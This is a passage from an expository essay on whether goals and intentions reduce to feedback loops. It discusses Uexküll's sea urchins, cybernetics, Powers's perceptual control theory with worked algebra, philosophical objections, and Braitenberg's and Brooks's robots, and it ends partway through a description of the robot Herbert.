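# Whether goals and intentions reduce to many simple feedback processes

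## What it would mean to reduce goals to feedback loops

Animals, people and some machines act as if they had goals. For example, a swallow flies south in autumn, and a guided missile turns when its target turns. Biologists, philosophers and engineers have disagreed since the 1940s about what such behaviour requires. Some hold that a goal is nothing more than many simple processes of sensing and acting, each running more or less independently. Others hold that a goal requires a single subject that has an end in mind and works out how to reach it.

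The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) said that when a dog runs, the dog moves its legs, but “when a sea urchin runs, the legs move the sea urchin”. The wording is from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's *The Foundations of Ethology* (1982), in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Getting Around* (2021). In this picture, a dog has one centre that directs its four legs. An urchin has many spines, tube feet and tiny pincers, and each responds to touch or chemicals through its own small circuit. Uexküll called the animal a “reflex republic”. When a starfish comes near, the spines part and the venomous pincers bite without direction from a central organ. The question is whether a person or a machine is more like the dog or the urchin.

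Lorenz backed the saying with an experiment that Uexküll had reported. The experimenter broke an urchin in half, sandpapered the inside of both halves to remove the tube-foot system and the nerves, and clipped the halves back together with a spring. The spines still moved in concert, and the urchin still fled from a starfish. The experiment shows less than Lorenz concluded, because the spines and pincers are on the outside of the shell, where the sandpaper didn't reach. According to *De Novo Assembly of the Genome of the Sea Urchin Paracentrotus lividus*, an urchin's appendages have their own sensory neurons, ganglia (clusters of nerve cells) and motor neurons, which connect to each other and to the main radial nerves. So the sanding removed the central nerves but probably left a lot of other nerve tissue behind.

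Newer work makes the urchin look less like a republic. In *Single-nucleus profiling highlights the all-brain echinoderm nervous system*, Paganos, Ullrich-Lüter and colleagues (2025) measured gene activity cell by cell in juvenile urchins and analysed 29 families of neurons. *Researchers discover an “all-body brain” in sea urchins*, a press release from the Museum für Naturkunde Berlin, one of the institutions involved, describes an integrated, brain-like system that runs through the whole body. However, gene activity identifies kinds of cell and doesn't show which cells steer the animal when it walks.

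Uexküll's saying also overstates how centrally a dog controls its legs. *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids* explains that vertebrates walk through the interaction of reflex loops, central pattern generators (nerve circuits that produce a rhythm by themselves) and higher centres such as the cerebrum. The saying is best read as a contrast between two designs that real animals combine.

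### Feedback, goals and intentions

A feedback loop is a process in which a system senses the effect of its own output and adjusts the output accordingly. A household thermostat set to 20 °C, for example, compares the room's temperature with that setting. If its sensor reads 18, the thermostat switches the boiler on, and the boiler warms the room until the sensor reads 20 and the thermostat switches it off. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the boiler starts again. The setting is called the reference value, or set point, and is the value at which the loop holds what it senses. Engineers call this negative feedback because the adjustment shrinks the difference between the sensed value and the set point, and they have equations for how fast and how closely such a loop settles. In an animal or a robot, the loop often runs from the sensors through the body's movements and the world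 back to the sensors, which makes it a sensorimotor loop.

Some feedback loops do not correct errors. Uexküll described a jellyfish, *Rhizostoma*, that swims by contracting its umbrella. Each contraction swings the clappers of eight bell-shaped organs against nerve pads, which triggers the next contraction. The output feeds back into the input, but nothing compares a reading with a standard. Anyone who reduces goals to feedback therefore has to specify which kind of feedback they mean.

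In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a test for goal-directed processes based only on behaviour. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes its two criteria. The first is plasticity, which means the system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. The second is persistence, which means internal changes compensate for disturbances and keep the system on course. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. A thermostat also passes, but only just. If it controls a boiler but no cooler, it can heat a cold room to 20 degrees but can't cool a hot one.

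A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever you release it, and rolls back if you nudge it, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel added a further requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude such cases. Roughly, the disturbance and the compensation must be free to vary independently, so that they match because of how the system is organised. The marble fails this requirement because gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the two together. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure. More fundamentally, he doubts that "goal-directed" names a natural category with a boundary for philosophers to discover.

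Goals are also distinct from functions. Okasha points out that a stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both, the two can differ. For example, freshwater plankton rise and sink through the day in response to light, which keeps the light around them fairly constant. But natural selection probably favoured this behaviour for a benefit that only correlates with light level, such as escape from predators.

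With artefacts, a designer takes the place of natural selection. A householder wants a warm room, but the thermostat regulates the temperature at its sensor. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the room will get cold even though the loop is working exactly as built. The designer's goal therefore differs from the value the system regulates, and it is a further question whether that value counts as the system's own goal. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, Ball (2023) thinks it does not. He writes that programming a robot gives it only “a kind of pseudo-agency”, because the designer imposes the goal from outside. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* is more hopeful about artificial systems, but requires that their goals develop through their own dynamics, and that they maintain these goals as internal objectives and regulate them by their own evaluation. Much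 depends on whether an outside origin disqualifies a goal. If it does, the same objection may apply to the householder, who did not choose to dislike the cold.

An intention is narrower than a goal. It is a commitment to act that settles what to do, guides later planning and controls the action while it is under way. A woman who has decided to take the 8.15 train tomorrow sets an alarm, turns down an invitation to breakfast, and stops weighing whether to go. A thermostat does nothing comparable, because it has no competing options to rule out and no later steps to plan around the present one. Philosophers used to analyse an intention as a desire paired with a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most philosophers of action now think this leaves something out. Michael Bratman's work on planning did much to persuade them. Showing that every goal reduces to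 feedback could therefore still leave intentions unexplained.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and plays its part in the system because it stands for that thing. A tourist whose mental map of Venice puts the station on the wrong side of the canal will walk the wrong way because of what the map represents. It is hard to know when simpler creatures have representations. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which push behaviour without standing for anything, can sometimes explain what an animal does as well as desires can. Bourrat and Barron (2026) acknowledge in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that it is still debated whether a bacterium swimming along a chemical gradient represents its surroundings.

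### Three meanings of “reducible”

The sentence "goals reduce to feedback loops" can express three different claims, which are easy to confuse. The identity claim is that a goal is some arrangement of loops, as water is H₂O. The explanation claim is that the loops and their surroundings completely explain goal-directed behaviour, without goals as a separate cause. The elimination claim is that the loops exist but goals do not. Only the first two are reductions, and both allow that goals exist.

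A film that the biologist David Rogers made through a microscope in the late 1950s helps to separate them. It shows a neutrophil, a kind of white blood cell, crawling between red blood cells after a single bacterium. The bacterium zigzags, the neutrophil follows, and in the end it engulfs the bacterium. Presumably the cell is sensing a chemical trail. Suppose that biochemists work out the whole process, receptor by receptor: a stronger reading on the left, more crawling to the left, a new reading. (They have some way to go. Ball notes that scientists do not fully understand even the chemotaxis of bacteria, their movement along chemical gradients.)

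A biologist could accept the explanation claim and reject elimination. She could grant that these loops explain every turn in the film and still maintain that the neutrophil was pursuing the bacterium. If the bacterium had gone right, the cell would have gone right too. The loops explain this fact about the cell, but explaining it doesn't make it any less true.

She can also reject identity. A missile steers toward a moving target with gyroscopes and fins, and if it has the same sort of goal as the neutrophil, that goal cannot be identical to the machinery of either. Defenders of identity usually reply that the pattern of the loop matters, whatever it is made of.

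Ball supports the biologist by pointing out that atoms have no emotions, yet few people conclude that emotions are an illusion. This comparison refutes one argument for eliminating goals, that they cannot be real because molecules have none. It does not establish that neutrophils have goals, since cells may also lack some of the things that molecules lack, such as souls.

Bourrat and Barron defend a position close to hers. They reject strong teleology, meaning purposes that no lower-level account could explain even in principle, but accept weak teleology, where such an account is possible and organisms remain candidates for having goals. They also argue that explanations in terms of goals are often useful because they are brief and suggest hypotheses. But this usefulness gives little reason to reject elimination, because they also find it useful to say that the heart is for pumping blood,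 or that a gene is trying to multiply, and they regard neither hearts nor genes as good candidates for having goals.

An eliminativist can therefore keep the vocabulary of goals. Okasha describes two versions of the view that humans project goals onto living things. According to one, goal talk is an anthropomorphic habit that biology ought to drop. According to the other, it is literally false but worth keeping as a heuristic.

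### How loops combine

The interesting proposals involve many feedback loops, since hardly anyone thinks a single loop amounts to a person. Much depends on how the loops connect.

Feedback loops can nest, so that one loop sets the target of another. When a driver keeps to her lane, an outer loop senses how far the car has drifted and sets a target angle for the steering wheel. An inner loop then works the arm muscles until the wheel reaches that angle. The outer loop doesn't control the muscles directly. Vertebrates control walking in a similar layered way, but *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids* reports that echinoderms, the group that includes urchins and brittle stars, appear to lack such a hierarchy.

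Loops can also compete for the same muscles. When a hungry deer smells a wolf near food, one loop acts to shorten the deer's distance to the food and another to lengthen its distance from the wolf. A simple fixed rule may settle the conflict, such as one by which the smell of a wolf suppresses feeding. In Uexküll's everyday example, our teeth are a constant danger to our tongue, and pain protects it by registering centrally and inhibiting the bite. Neither mechanism requires comparing outcomes, which would be a far more demanding way to settle the conflict.

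The loops may also be connected only through the world. Thermostats in two adjoining rooms can affect each other with no wire between them, because when one heats its room, warmth leaks through the wall and the other switches off sooner. Uexküll believed that sea urchins avoid attacking their own parts in much this way. An urchin's pincers grab almost anything that approaches, but never its own tube feet. He attributed this to a substance in the skin, which he named autodermin, that blocks the grabbing reflex when two patches of the animal's skin touch, without any message passing from foot to pincer.

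Loosely coupled parts can still produce orderly behaviour as a whole. The long-spined urchin *Diadema africanum* moves toward dark objects although it has neither eyes nor a central brain, and *A model of decentralized vision in the sea urchin Diadema africanum* models how scattered sensors could make this possible. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* argues more generally that simple negative feedbacks can interact to produce more complex goals, provided that the parts work together coherently. Whether such coherence is enough to make many loops into one agent is a harder question, and people who accept all of the points above disagree about it.

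### The planning subject and its rivals

The opposing view explains action by reasons. On the standard account, which comes chiefly from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, a person acts intentionally when she acts for a reason, and a reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. For example, she lights the stove because she wants the room warmer and believes the stove will warm it. Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the movement, and cause it in the right way. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the account take desires and beliefs to be representations, and an agent must be able to reason from their contents.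 An agent that also has lasting intentions, and plans that it fills in over days or years, is a planning subject, a single agent that represents ends, compares ways to reach them and directs its parts accordingly. This view does not require an immaterial self. Davidson also explains action by causes, but he disagrees with those who reduce goals to feedback loops about which kind of cause action requires.

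There are five competing views of what goals and intentions are. Control theorists in psychology identify a goal with the reference value of a control loop, usually one loop in a nested stack. A school of robotics associated with Rodney Brooks treats a goal as an observer's summary of many simple behaviours, none of which contains it. Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold that having a goal means behaving in ways that people can best predict by ascribing that goal. Theorists of biological organisation trace goals to the processes by which living things maintain themselves. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* quotes Mossio and Bich as saying that, for organisms, “their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing”. Planning theorists such as Bratman hold that intentions, at least, come from a subject that commits itself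 to a course of action and builds its further plans around that commitment.

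## Goals as reference values of control loops

The view that a goal is part of a feedback loop came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as what systems do when they reduce the difference between the present state and an intended one. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth joined the two men, and *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) applied the idea to machines, animals and people.

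They look at what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, and ignore how it works inside. They sort behaviour by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that steers by its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock isn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands don't move toward a final condition.

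Rosenblueth and colleagues divide purposeful behaviour again by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. The torpedo receives such signals continuously, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before anything new it sees could affect its muscles. They call only behaviour with continuing correction "teleological", and they divide this class by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

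People often summarise the paper as identifying purpose with negative feedback, and it comes close to doing so, on the ground that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. A snake striking at a frog is hard to fit to this summary, because the snake sees the frog before it strikes, but nothing corrects an error once the strike begins. By the end, the paper settles on a narrower claim, that teleological behaviour is behaviour controlled by the remaining error, the difference between the object's present state and the final one.

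The paper's best evidence is medical. A machine that steers toward a light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot further each time until it misses. Something very similar happens in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. They show no obvious problem at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings further and further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The tremor is good evidence that drinking from a glass involves negative feedback, but weaker evidence that the goal of drinking consists in that feedback, because the patient still has the goal when the feedback has gone wrong.

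The paper also leaves it unclear where a goal is. The torpedo's goal is in the world, where it gives off signals. The drinker's goal seems to be inside the drinker, because Rosenblueth and colleagues write that people select a purpose rather than a movement, and that the purpose of a voluntary act is a "physiological fact". This is hard to reconcile with a method that ignores physiology. Cziko (2000), in *The Things We Do*, complains that early cybernetics, as the new field came to be called, never made clear how a system represents its purpose, where the purpose comes from, or how the system varies its actions to produce a result despite unpredictable disturbances.

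### Control of perception

The American researcher William Powers placed the goal inside the control loop. In his perceptual control theory, organisms control what they perceive, and they vary their actions to keep those perceptions at their reference values. A driver, for example, keeps her view of the road ahead steady, but her hands move quite differently on a windy day. The reference signal is the quantity inside the loop that carries the reference value. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) writes, "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose."

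Powers thought psychologists had missed this because of a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Engineers build machines whose users set the reference from outside, so the diagram showed the reference signal as an arrow marked "input", and psychologists mistook the arrow for a stimulus. Yin (2013) makes the same complaint in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*. He thinks the mistake led psychologists to place the comparison between perception and reference in the environment, and to treat the organism as merely a device that receives an error and reacts to it.

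The theory rests on simple algebra. Let *p* be the temperature that a heating system senses, *r* its reference value, and *o* the number of degrees that the heating adds. Let *d*, the disturbance, be the temperature the room would have without any heating. Then:

p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

*G* is the gain, the number of degrees of heating that the system supplies for each degree of error. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

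p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

With G = 100, r = 20 and d = −10, *p* is 1990/101, or about 19.7. The heating is adding 29.7 degrees. If the weather turns colder and *d* drops to −20, the heating adds 39.6 degrees and the room cools only to 19.6. So ten degrees of bad weather cost the room a tenth of a degree, whereas turning the dial up by ten degrees would warm it by 9.9. The system has no thermometer outdoors and never works out how much heat the weather calls for. It needs only the error. (The equations describe where a loop settles. A badly damped loop, like the one behind the patient's tremor, may not settle at all.)

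Powers tested this on people. A practised subject used a control stick to try to keep a bar of light level with a row of dots on a screen, while a computer pushed the bar up and down by a random amount the subject could not see. The bar strayed by only about 2 per cent of its full range. The stick's movements nearly mirrored the hidden disturbance, with a correlation normally above 0.99, while the correlation between the stick and the bar was normally below 0.1. An experimenter looking for the stimulus behind the hand movements would therefore have ruled out the bar's position, even though the disturbance could affect the subject only through the bar.

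In another run Powers changed the way the stick moved the bar, so that the same push had a larger effect near the edges of the screen than at the centre. The subjects adjusted their hand movements, most without noticing anything. When he plotted hand position against disturbance, the curve was the inverse of the function he had put into the computer, so he could learn almost nothing about the person from it. Powers calls this the behavioural illusion. Yin gives the everyday example of a man who holds an umbrella upright in the wind, his arm muscles working in step with the gusts. The wind and the arm are just pushing on the same umbrella from opposite sides, but it looks as if his nervous system converts wind into muscle contraction.

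The theory also makes predictions about animals. Suppose a rat must press a lever a fixed number of times for each food pellet and controls the rate at which pellets arrive, with a reference of two a minute. It should press 20 times a minute when each pellet requires ten presses, and 40 times when each requires twenty. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should press half as often, and with two free pellets it should stop. Powers reports that animals work faster when food requires more presses and slower when free food arrives, though he allows that if the number of presses were extreme, the effort itself would become a further disturbance.

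None of this establishes that all behaviour works this way. Powers chose his six demonstrations from dozens because they were easy to replicate, and in the simplest one he told the subjects what to control. The demonstrations do show that a person's movements can be a poor guide to what the person is trying to achieve.

### The test for the controlled variable

Powers proposed a test for identifying which variables a system controls. An observer guesses at a variable, disturbs it, and calculates how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it moves much less, something is probably controlling it. The observer then stops the system from sensing the variable. If the variable still barely moves when disturbed, the system wasn't controlling it through that sensor.

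To demonstrate the test, Powers put four bars on the screen, each with its own random disturbance. One stick moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. Subjects picked one bar and held it still. For each bar, he compared how much it moved with how much it would have moved if the stick and the disturbance were unrelated. He scored this on a scale where 0 means no control and more negative numbers mean tighter control. The chosen bar typically scored between −4 and −9. The other three scored between −1 and +1 on short runs, and close to 0 on ten-minute runs. Subjects lost control of the chosen bar when it was covered with cardboard, but covering the others had no effect.

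Subjects could also control more abstract things, such as the difference in height between two bars or the alignment of three bars in a straight line. Powers counted sixteen possibilities on this screen. Every movement of the stick affected all sixteen, so nobody could have told from the hand movements alone which one a subject was controlling, but the test can identify it. For the thermostat with a candle under its sensor, the test would also correctly identify the controlled variable as the temperature at the sensor, regardless of what the householder wanted.

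### Stacks of loops

A person controls many things at once, and Powers arranged the loops in a hierarchy, nested like the driver's loops for lane position and wheel angle. Yin writes that a higher system specifies what a lower system should sense, but not what it should do. A higher loop can't take over the muscles, he explains, because the lower loop would sense the result as a disturbance and cancel it. The higher loop has to change the lower loop's reference instead.

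Going up the hierarchy explains why someone does a thing, and going down explains how. The upward series has to stop somewhere, and Yin ends it at "essential variables" such as blood pressure, body temperature and blood sugar, which an animal must keep within limits or die. For blood pressure, he locates the reference in brainstem neurons with a built-in rate of firing. A newborn baby already has loops of this kind, but they give it few ways to act. It can sweat when it is hot but can't leave a burning room. In Yin's account, the rest of the hierarchy develops to provide better ways of keeping these variables within limits.

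This account works well for a driver who slows down on ice, but less well for someone who runs into a burning house to rescue a stranger's child. A perceptual control theorist can always posit a loop whose reference value is the child's safety, but then the rescuer's own essential variables are not at the top of the hierarchy.

Loops in separate bodies can also interact. The sociologists Clark McPhail and Charles Tucker worked with Powers on a simulation of crowds in which each simulated person has a few loops that control the person's distance from a destination or another person and prevent collisions. Powers (2004), in *CROWD for Windows*, describes some of the ready-made scenes, in which disciples follow a guru, goslings trail a mother goose, and everyone in a rabble heads for the same spot and competes for the centre. Tucker, Schweingruber and McPhail (1999), in *Simulating arcs and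 rings in gatherings*, used a simulator based on the same theory to study the arcs and rings that people commonly form.

Each simulated person controls his own distances, and the ring forms as a result. No one has a ring as a reference value. On Powers's theory, an observer would be wrong to say that the crowd was trying to surround the guru, because nothing in the crowd senses the ring or compares it with a standard. The simulation shows only that a few loops per person are enough to produce such shapes. Real crowds may form them in some other way.

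### When two loops disagree

The test for the controlled variable has a weakness, which the same algebra brings out. Put a cooler with a reference of 20 and a heater with a reference of 30 in one room, and give each a gain of 100. The room's temperature is now the sum of both outputs and the disturbance, and it settles at:

p = (100 × 20 + 100 × 30 + d) / 201 = (5000 + d) / 201

With d = 0, this is about 24.9. A ten-degree change in the weather now changes the room's temperature by only a twentieth of a degree, so the room is steadier than before. An observer who applied the test would conclude that something was controlling the temperature at about 25. But neither machine has 25 as its reference. A single machine with a reference of 25 and a gain of 200 would produce the same equation, and so would a pair of machines set to 10 and 40.

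The difference is in the effort. To hold the room at 24.9 with d = 0, the heater has to add 512 degrees while the cooler removes 488. No real heater could do that, so suppose each machine can change the temperature by at most 100 degrees in either direction.

| Temperature with both machines off (*d*) | Cooler, set to 20 | Heater, set to 30 | Actual temperature (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −79.2 | +100 | 20.8 |
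| 22 | −100 | +100 | 22 |
| 28 | −100 | +100 | 28 |
| 50 | −100 | +79.2 | 29.2 |

Whenever *d* is between 21 and 29, both machines run at full power and cancel each other. The room has the same temperature as it would with both off, so no disturbance in that range is corrected. The test would therefore detect no control of the temperature, although two control loops were acting on it.

So the test can indicate a goal that no loop has and miss two goals that exist. When a single loop with high gain acts on a variable, the value it holds is a good estimate of its reference. When several loops act on the same variable, an observer can at best infer an average of their references, weighted by their gains. To recover the individual references, the observer has to separate the loops. This is easy in the room, where the temperature rises to nearly 30 when the cooler is unplugged. It is harder with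 a boy who wants to stroke a dog but is afraid of it, and stands two metres away. He moves back when the dog comes closer and follows when it walks away, but he may not have a goal of staying two metres from it.

### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor was the first serious critic of the 1943 paper. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he attacked nearly all of the paper's definitions. If behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, he argued, then a motionless object behaves whenever things move around it. If a goal is a final condition correlated with some event, then a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January has reached a goal. A roulette wheel, the 1943 paper's example of a machine built to be purposeless, would become purposeful if someone added a weight to it. Taylor also doubted that anyone could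 say which of a machine's many effects was its goal without tacitly relying on its users' purposes.

His most damaging objection concerns goals that don't exist or that nobody reaches. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had given an example in 1918, a search for a pin where there is none. The search plainly has a goal, even though an absent pin gives off no signals and the search can't end in a correlation with it.

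Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*. They held that purpose is useful in science only if an observer can recognise it from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever is acting. They also complained that Taylor hadn't explained what he took purpose to be. Taylor accepted the complaint and proposed that behaviour is purposive when it results from a desire for something in the future and a belief, perhaps a tacit one, about how to bring it about. Rosenblueth and Wiener's requirement is reasonable as a rule of method, but it does little to solve the problem of the missing pin. An observer may well recognise a search when she sees one, but what she recognises still can't be a relation between the searcher and the pin.

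Perceptual control theory answers this objection much better, because it puts the reference value inside the system. If a boiler set to 20 is too weak to heat a freezing house above 12, its reference is still 20. The person looking for a pin has a reference for seeing a pin and a perception that doesn't yet match it. A single loop is enough for these cases, and a hierarchy extends the answer to more abstract goals, since higher loops can control perceptions made up of many lower ones.

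The answer is less convincing when applied to a researcher looking for the first cure for a disease. The theory requires some state in her that would respond to a cure if she found one, though it has never had a cure to respond to. That state must also be able to respond mistakenly, because researchers sometimes think they have found a cure when they haven't. A state that can be wrong in this way is close to a representation, so Taylor could fairly say that the theory has reintroduced his beliefs and desires under another name.

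The test for the controlled variable rules out the stopped clock, because its hands stay wherever someone moves them. The test also identifies which of a machine's effects it controls, regardless of what its users want. The weighted wheel is a harder case, because it swings back when someone turns it.

### What counts as feedback

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, pointed out that both sides of this dispute had accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. The critics had objected to the behaviourism and the word "teleological", but not to "feedback". Powers was more exact, classifying systems by the sign and size of their loop gain, but knowing the gain doesn't settle what counts as a loop.

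If a door has a weak spring and we add a second one a hundred times as stiff, a push that would have opened the door by a distance *d* opens it by *d*/101. This is the heating system's equation with a gain of 100 and a reference value of zero. Nobody thinks the door has the goal of being shut, at least not in the way that a guided missile might have the goal of hitting its target. The weighted wheel and the marble in the bowl are the same sort of case.

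Unlike the spring, the heating system has a sensor, which somebody could cover, and draws on its own supply of energy. This seems to me the right way to distinguish the two, and the last step of Powers's test uses the same distinction. But it requires looking inside the system, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had set out to avoid.

### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that a mechanism can serve a purpose without having one of its own. A torpedo serves the purposes of the navy that fired it, and if it misses, that is bad for the navy but not for the torpedo. Jonas thought that living things are different because they must keep their metabolism going to exist. *Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) reconstructs his case for purposes in nature. One step is that science excludes purposes by method, so it hasn't shown that there are none.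 Another is that evolution makes it implausible that only humans have them. Both steps support the idea that animals have purposes, but neither gives a reason to think that a machine couldn't.

Powers and Yin accept the objection for a thermostat, whose reference belongs to its user, but they say that an organism is different because its references come from within. A hierarchy explains this well for the lower loops. For example, another loop in the driver, rather than someone outside her, sets the angle at which she holds the wheel.

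But the hierarchy does not explain where its highest references come from. No higher loop in the animal set the reference for blood pressure. Natural selection presumably did, much as a designer sets the references in a machine. The reply also implies more than Powers and Yin want. Suppose an engineer connects a car's cruise control to a loop that keeps a safe distance from the car in front, so that the distance loop sets the speed. The reference for speed now comes from inside the car, and the driver sets only the distance. If a goal is the system's own because it comes from inside, the car now has a goal of its own. The hierarchy therefore answers Jonas's objection for every loop except the highest, which is the one his objection was about.

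### Deliberate action

Killeen, Tillery and Cabrera (2025) try to account for free, deliberate action in the most ambitious recent version of the view. Their article *Agency*, in *The Journal of General Psychology*, describes action as a series of nested control systems that runs from clearly automatic to clearly voluntary. The lowest level consists of muscle spindles, which are sensors inside the muscles whose sensitivity the nervous system can adjust. Reflexes come next, followed by operant responses, which are actions an animal learns from their consequences. Higher modules set the goals at each level.

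When an action becomes a habit, it moves to a lower level and runs automatically. A change of emotional state or an unexpected change in the situation moves it back up. For example, a man who drives the same way to work every day may hardly notice the route until he finds a street closed and has to think. According to Killeen and colleagues, this is when the highest level, the Self, reconsiders means and ends. They describe the Self as the brain's model of the agent, but deny that it is a separate thing, calling it "a colloquy of command modules wearing the avatar of the agent". The Self simulates possible actions with the same neural systems that would carry them out, and the simulated results feel pleasant or unpleasant much as real ones would. Positive feedback then holds attention on the most salient perceptions and goals while a plan forms.

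A plain control loop compares one perception with one reference, so it can't compare two ways of getting to work, but a system that simulates both can. However, a system that models itself, tries out alternatives and then directs its parts has most of what makes a subject that plans. If Killeen and colleagues are right, control loops can make up a planner, which reduces planning to control loops without eliminating it.

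It is less clear that such a system would have intentions. Positive feedback might explain how one plan comes to hold a person's attention, but the woman who has decided to take the 8.15 train still intends to take it while she is asleep or thinking about dinner. The colloquy also needs a way to resolve conflicts among its modules. If one module's reference is 20 and another's is 30, and nothing can change either reference, the modules will work against each other like the heater and the cooler in the same room.

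## Goals as an observer's summary of simple behaviours

In a stack of control loops, every loop has a reference value, so one can always point to some part of the system as holding a goal. In the 1980s, some roboticists built machines that seemed to pursue a goal although, in their view, none of the parts held one. The idea is easiest to understand from an imaginary machine in *Vehicles*, a 1984 book by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg.

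The machine is a small cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor run faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the cart swings left until it faces the lamp. Both wheels speed up as it gets closer, and it hits the lamp hard. Braitenberg calls this cart "AGGRESSIVE, obviously", in a passage reproduced in University of Sussex lecture notes. If the wires run straight back instead of crossing, the cart turns away from the lamp and slows down in the dark, and he calls it a coward. If the straight wires slow the motors instead of speeding them up, the cart turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it, which he describes as love.

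Powers's test would show that the aggressive cart controls its direction relative to the lamp, because it turns back when you turn it aside, unless you cover its sensors. But the cart has no reference signal. A control theorist can say that its reference is a difference of zero between the two sensors, but that zero follows from how the wires run and isn't held in any part of the cart.

Braitenberg points out that many different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, so nobody can be sure what is inside a machine without opening it. He adds that "when we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity". Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a class exercise on his vehicles, quotes this passage. The exercise has students show three light-seeking robots, two with bulbs on their backs, to three people and note whether the viewers say the robots "like" or "want" things.

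The first point is correct, but the second doesn't follow from it. If behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, an observer may underestimate the machinery as easily as overestimate it. Someone who measured the temperature of the room where a heater and a cooler were running at full power would have concluded that nothing was controlling it. Whether people tend to overestimate is a psychological question, and the answer probably depends on whether the machine moves about like an animal.

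### Layers without a centre

Rodney Brooks began building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1984, partly in reaction to earlier robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s. Shakey sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, used the model to plan its actions, and then carried them out. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes such robots as extremely slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available and worked in rooms their builders had simplified. Perception and model-building took up most of the computing time. In some experiments with Shakey, a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, perhaps once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not perceive the move, and at best detected later that something had changed.

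Brooks thought a robot could mostly do without a model of the world, because it could look again whenever it needed to know something. His design, the subsumption architecture, consists of layers that each connect sensors to motors. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes each layer as a network of finite state machines, which are tiny programs that are always in one of a few states. A machine changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The messages are small numbers, sometimes a single bit. The machines share no data, and no central program keeps a picture of the world or decides what to do.

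An engineer adds a layer by tapping into the wires of the existing layers. A message sent through a tap can inhibit the wire, which blocks whatever was travelling along it, or suppress it, which replaces the original message with the new one. On most of the robots the effect lasts less than a tenth of a second, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. When it stops, the lower layer carries on as before.

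Left alone, Brooks's first robot, Allen, sat in the middle of a room, and when somebody came near, it scurried away.

 

Allen's lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so a person one metre away produced a push four times as strong as a wall two metres away. The layer added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, drove the robot in the resulting direction. A second layer picked a random heading about every ten seconds, added it to the pushes, and sent the sum to the wheels in place of the first layer's output. With both layers running, Allen wandered without bumping into things.

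Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, each had a layer that drew them toward moving objects and another that stopped them when something was too close. Together, these layers made each car follow a moving object at a short distance. That distance was not a target in either layer, just as the boy who is afraid of the dog may have no goal of standing two metres from it. The whole program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates.

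Genghis, a six-legged robot, comes closest to Uexküll's sea urchin. It had no central record of where its body was. It did not even have a record for each leg, because different parts of the network controlled a single leg's motors. It still walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat.

### Herbert and the soda can

Jonathan Connell, a member of Brooks's laboratory, programmed a more ambitious robot called Herbert to wander through offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them back to where it had started. Each of its modules read some sensors and passed commands to a network with fixed priorities, which settled conflicts and drove the motors. The modules sent each other no messages, and none kept information for longer than three seconds.

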